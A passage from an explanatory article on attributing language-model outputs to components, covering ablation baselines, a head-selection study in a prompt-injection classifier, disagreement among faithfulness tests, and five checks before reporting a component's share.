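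The replacement value made a difference here too. Restoring components began to help sooner when the replacements were outputs from formulas without a sine instead of averages. But with every component replaced this way, sine was still among the model's top three choices 24% of the time, compared with 0% for averages, so the replacement had not fully removed the information.

Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) compared three ways of choosing heads in a classifier that detects prompt injection, which is text designed to make a language model ignore its instructions. One criterion was the head's direct contribution to the logit difference between "injection" and "benign". The second was the head's share of the residual stream, regardless of which class it favored, and the third combined the two. They ablated six heads at a time and measured F1, a score that penalizes both missed attacks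 and false alarms:

| Prompts used to choose the heads | Direct contribution | Share of the stream | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that the model caught | −0.009 | −0.007 | −0.014 |
| Harmless prompts that it let through | −0.015 | −0.009 | −0.009 |

Removing the heads chosen by the combined score did the most damage for attacks, while removing those chosen by direct contribution did the most for harmless prompts. All the drops are small, and the comparison doesn't include random heads, so it's unclear how much damage removing any six heads would do. The heads chosen by direct contribution on harmless prompts mattered mainly for attacks, since without them the model missed 273 more attacks and correctly passed 47 more harmless prompts.

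### Which explanation is more faithful?

Scores are causally faithful if they match the effects of interventions, but there are many interventions to choose from and many ways to measure a match. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that three established tests can each rank a different explanation of the same output highest.

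Their example is a model with four inputs and an output of 20. Removing the inputs one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The first test, infidelity, is the average squared difference between each input's credit and the drop from removing it. Sufficiency keeps only the two inputs with the most credit and measures how far the output falls, so a small fall is better. Comprehensiveness removes those two inputs instead, so a large fall is better.

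| Credits for the four inputs | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The best result on each test is in bold. The first explanation perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single input, but its top two inputs alone produce an output of only 1. The tests give different results because the inputs interact, so the effect of removing one depends on which others are present.

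Shanklin and colleagues argue that none of these tests is the correct one in general. A faithful explanation has to be accurate about the model, but a list of credits can't be checked for accuracy until someone decides what the credits should predict, which changes to test them on, and how to combine the results. The purpose of the explanation can settle some of these choices. For example, when a US lender rejects a credit application, it must tell the applicant the principal reasons, and the rules on such notices narrow the choice of test but don't fully determine it.

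Their examples concern a model's inputs, but the argument also applies to components. H1's contribution of 5 correctly measures its direct effect but not its total effect. The low correlations in *reward-lens* are evidence against using direct contributions to predict total effects, but they don't show that the contributions are wrong about direct effects.

### Checks before reporting a share

Most of the problems above are avoidable or at least detectable. Five checks cover the main ones.

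1. **State the target, the baseline and the denominator.** H1's share of 60% and its share of 167% are both correct, and a reader can't interpret either without knowing these choices.

2. **Give the signed contributions in logits, along with the cancellation ratio.** Readers can then calculate whichever share they prefer and see how much of it depends on cancellation. They should also know whether the components are layers, heads or neurons.

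3. **Replace the component's input with input from unrelated text.** If its contribution hardly changes, the component isn't responding to this prompt, however large its share. This test exposed the constant contribution of head L0H2 in GELU-4L. It works best on several prompts with different right answers.

4. **Compare the direct effect with the total effect, using the same baseline and positions for both.** A gap between the two calls for a look at each later component's contribution before and after the removal, which can separate changes in what those components write from changes in the normalization. The comparison should cover enough prompts to show how much the gap varies, and it should keep the signs.

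5. **Use matched controls.** A selected group of heads should do more damage than random groups of the same size from the same layers, and ideally more than heads with equally large contributions that don't fit the proposed explanation. If the claim is that the heads serve one task, they should also matter more for that task than for others, compared with what random groups show, which the heads in the GPT-2 small audit did not clearly do. Choosing the heads on one set of prompts and testing them on another keeps chance differences from counting as evidence.
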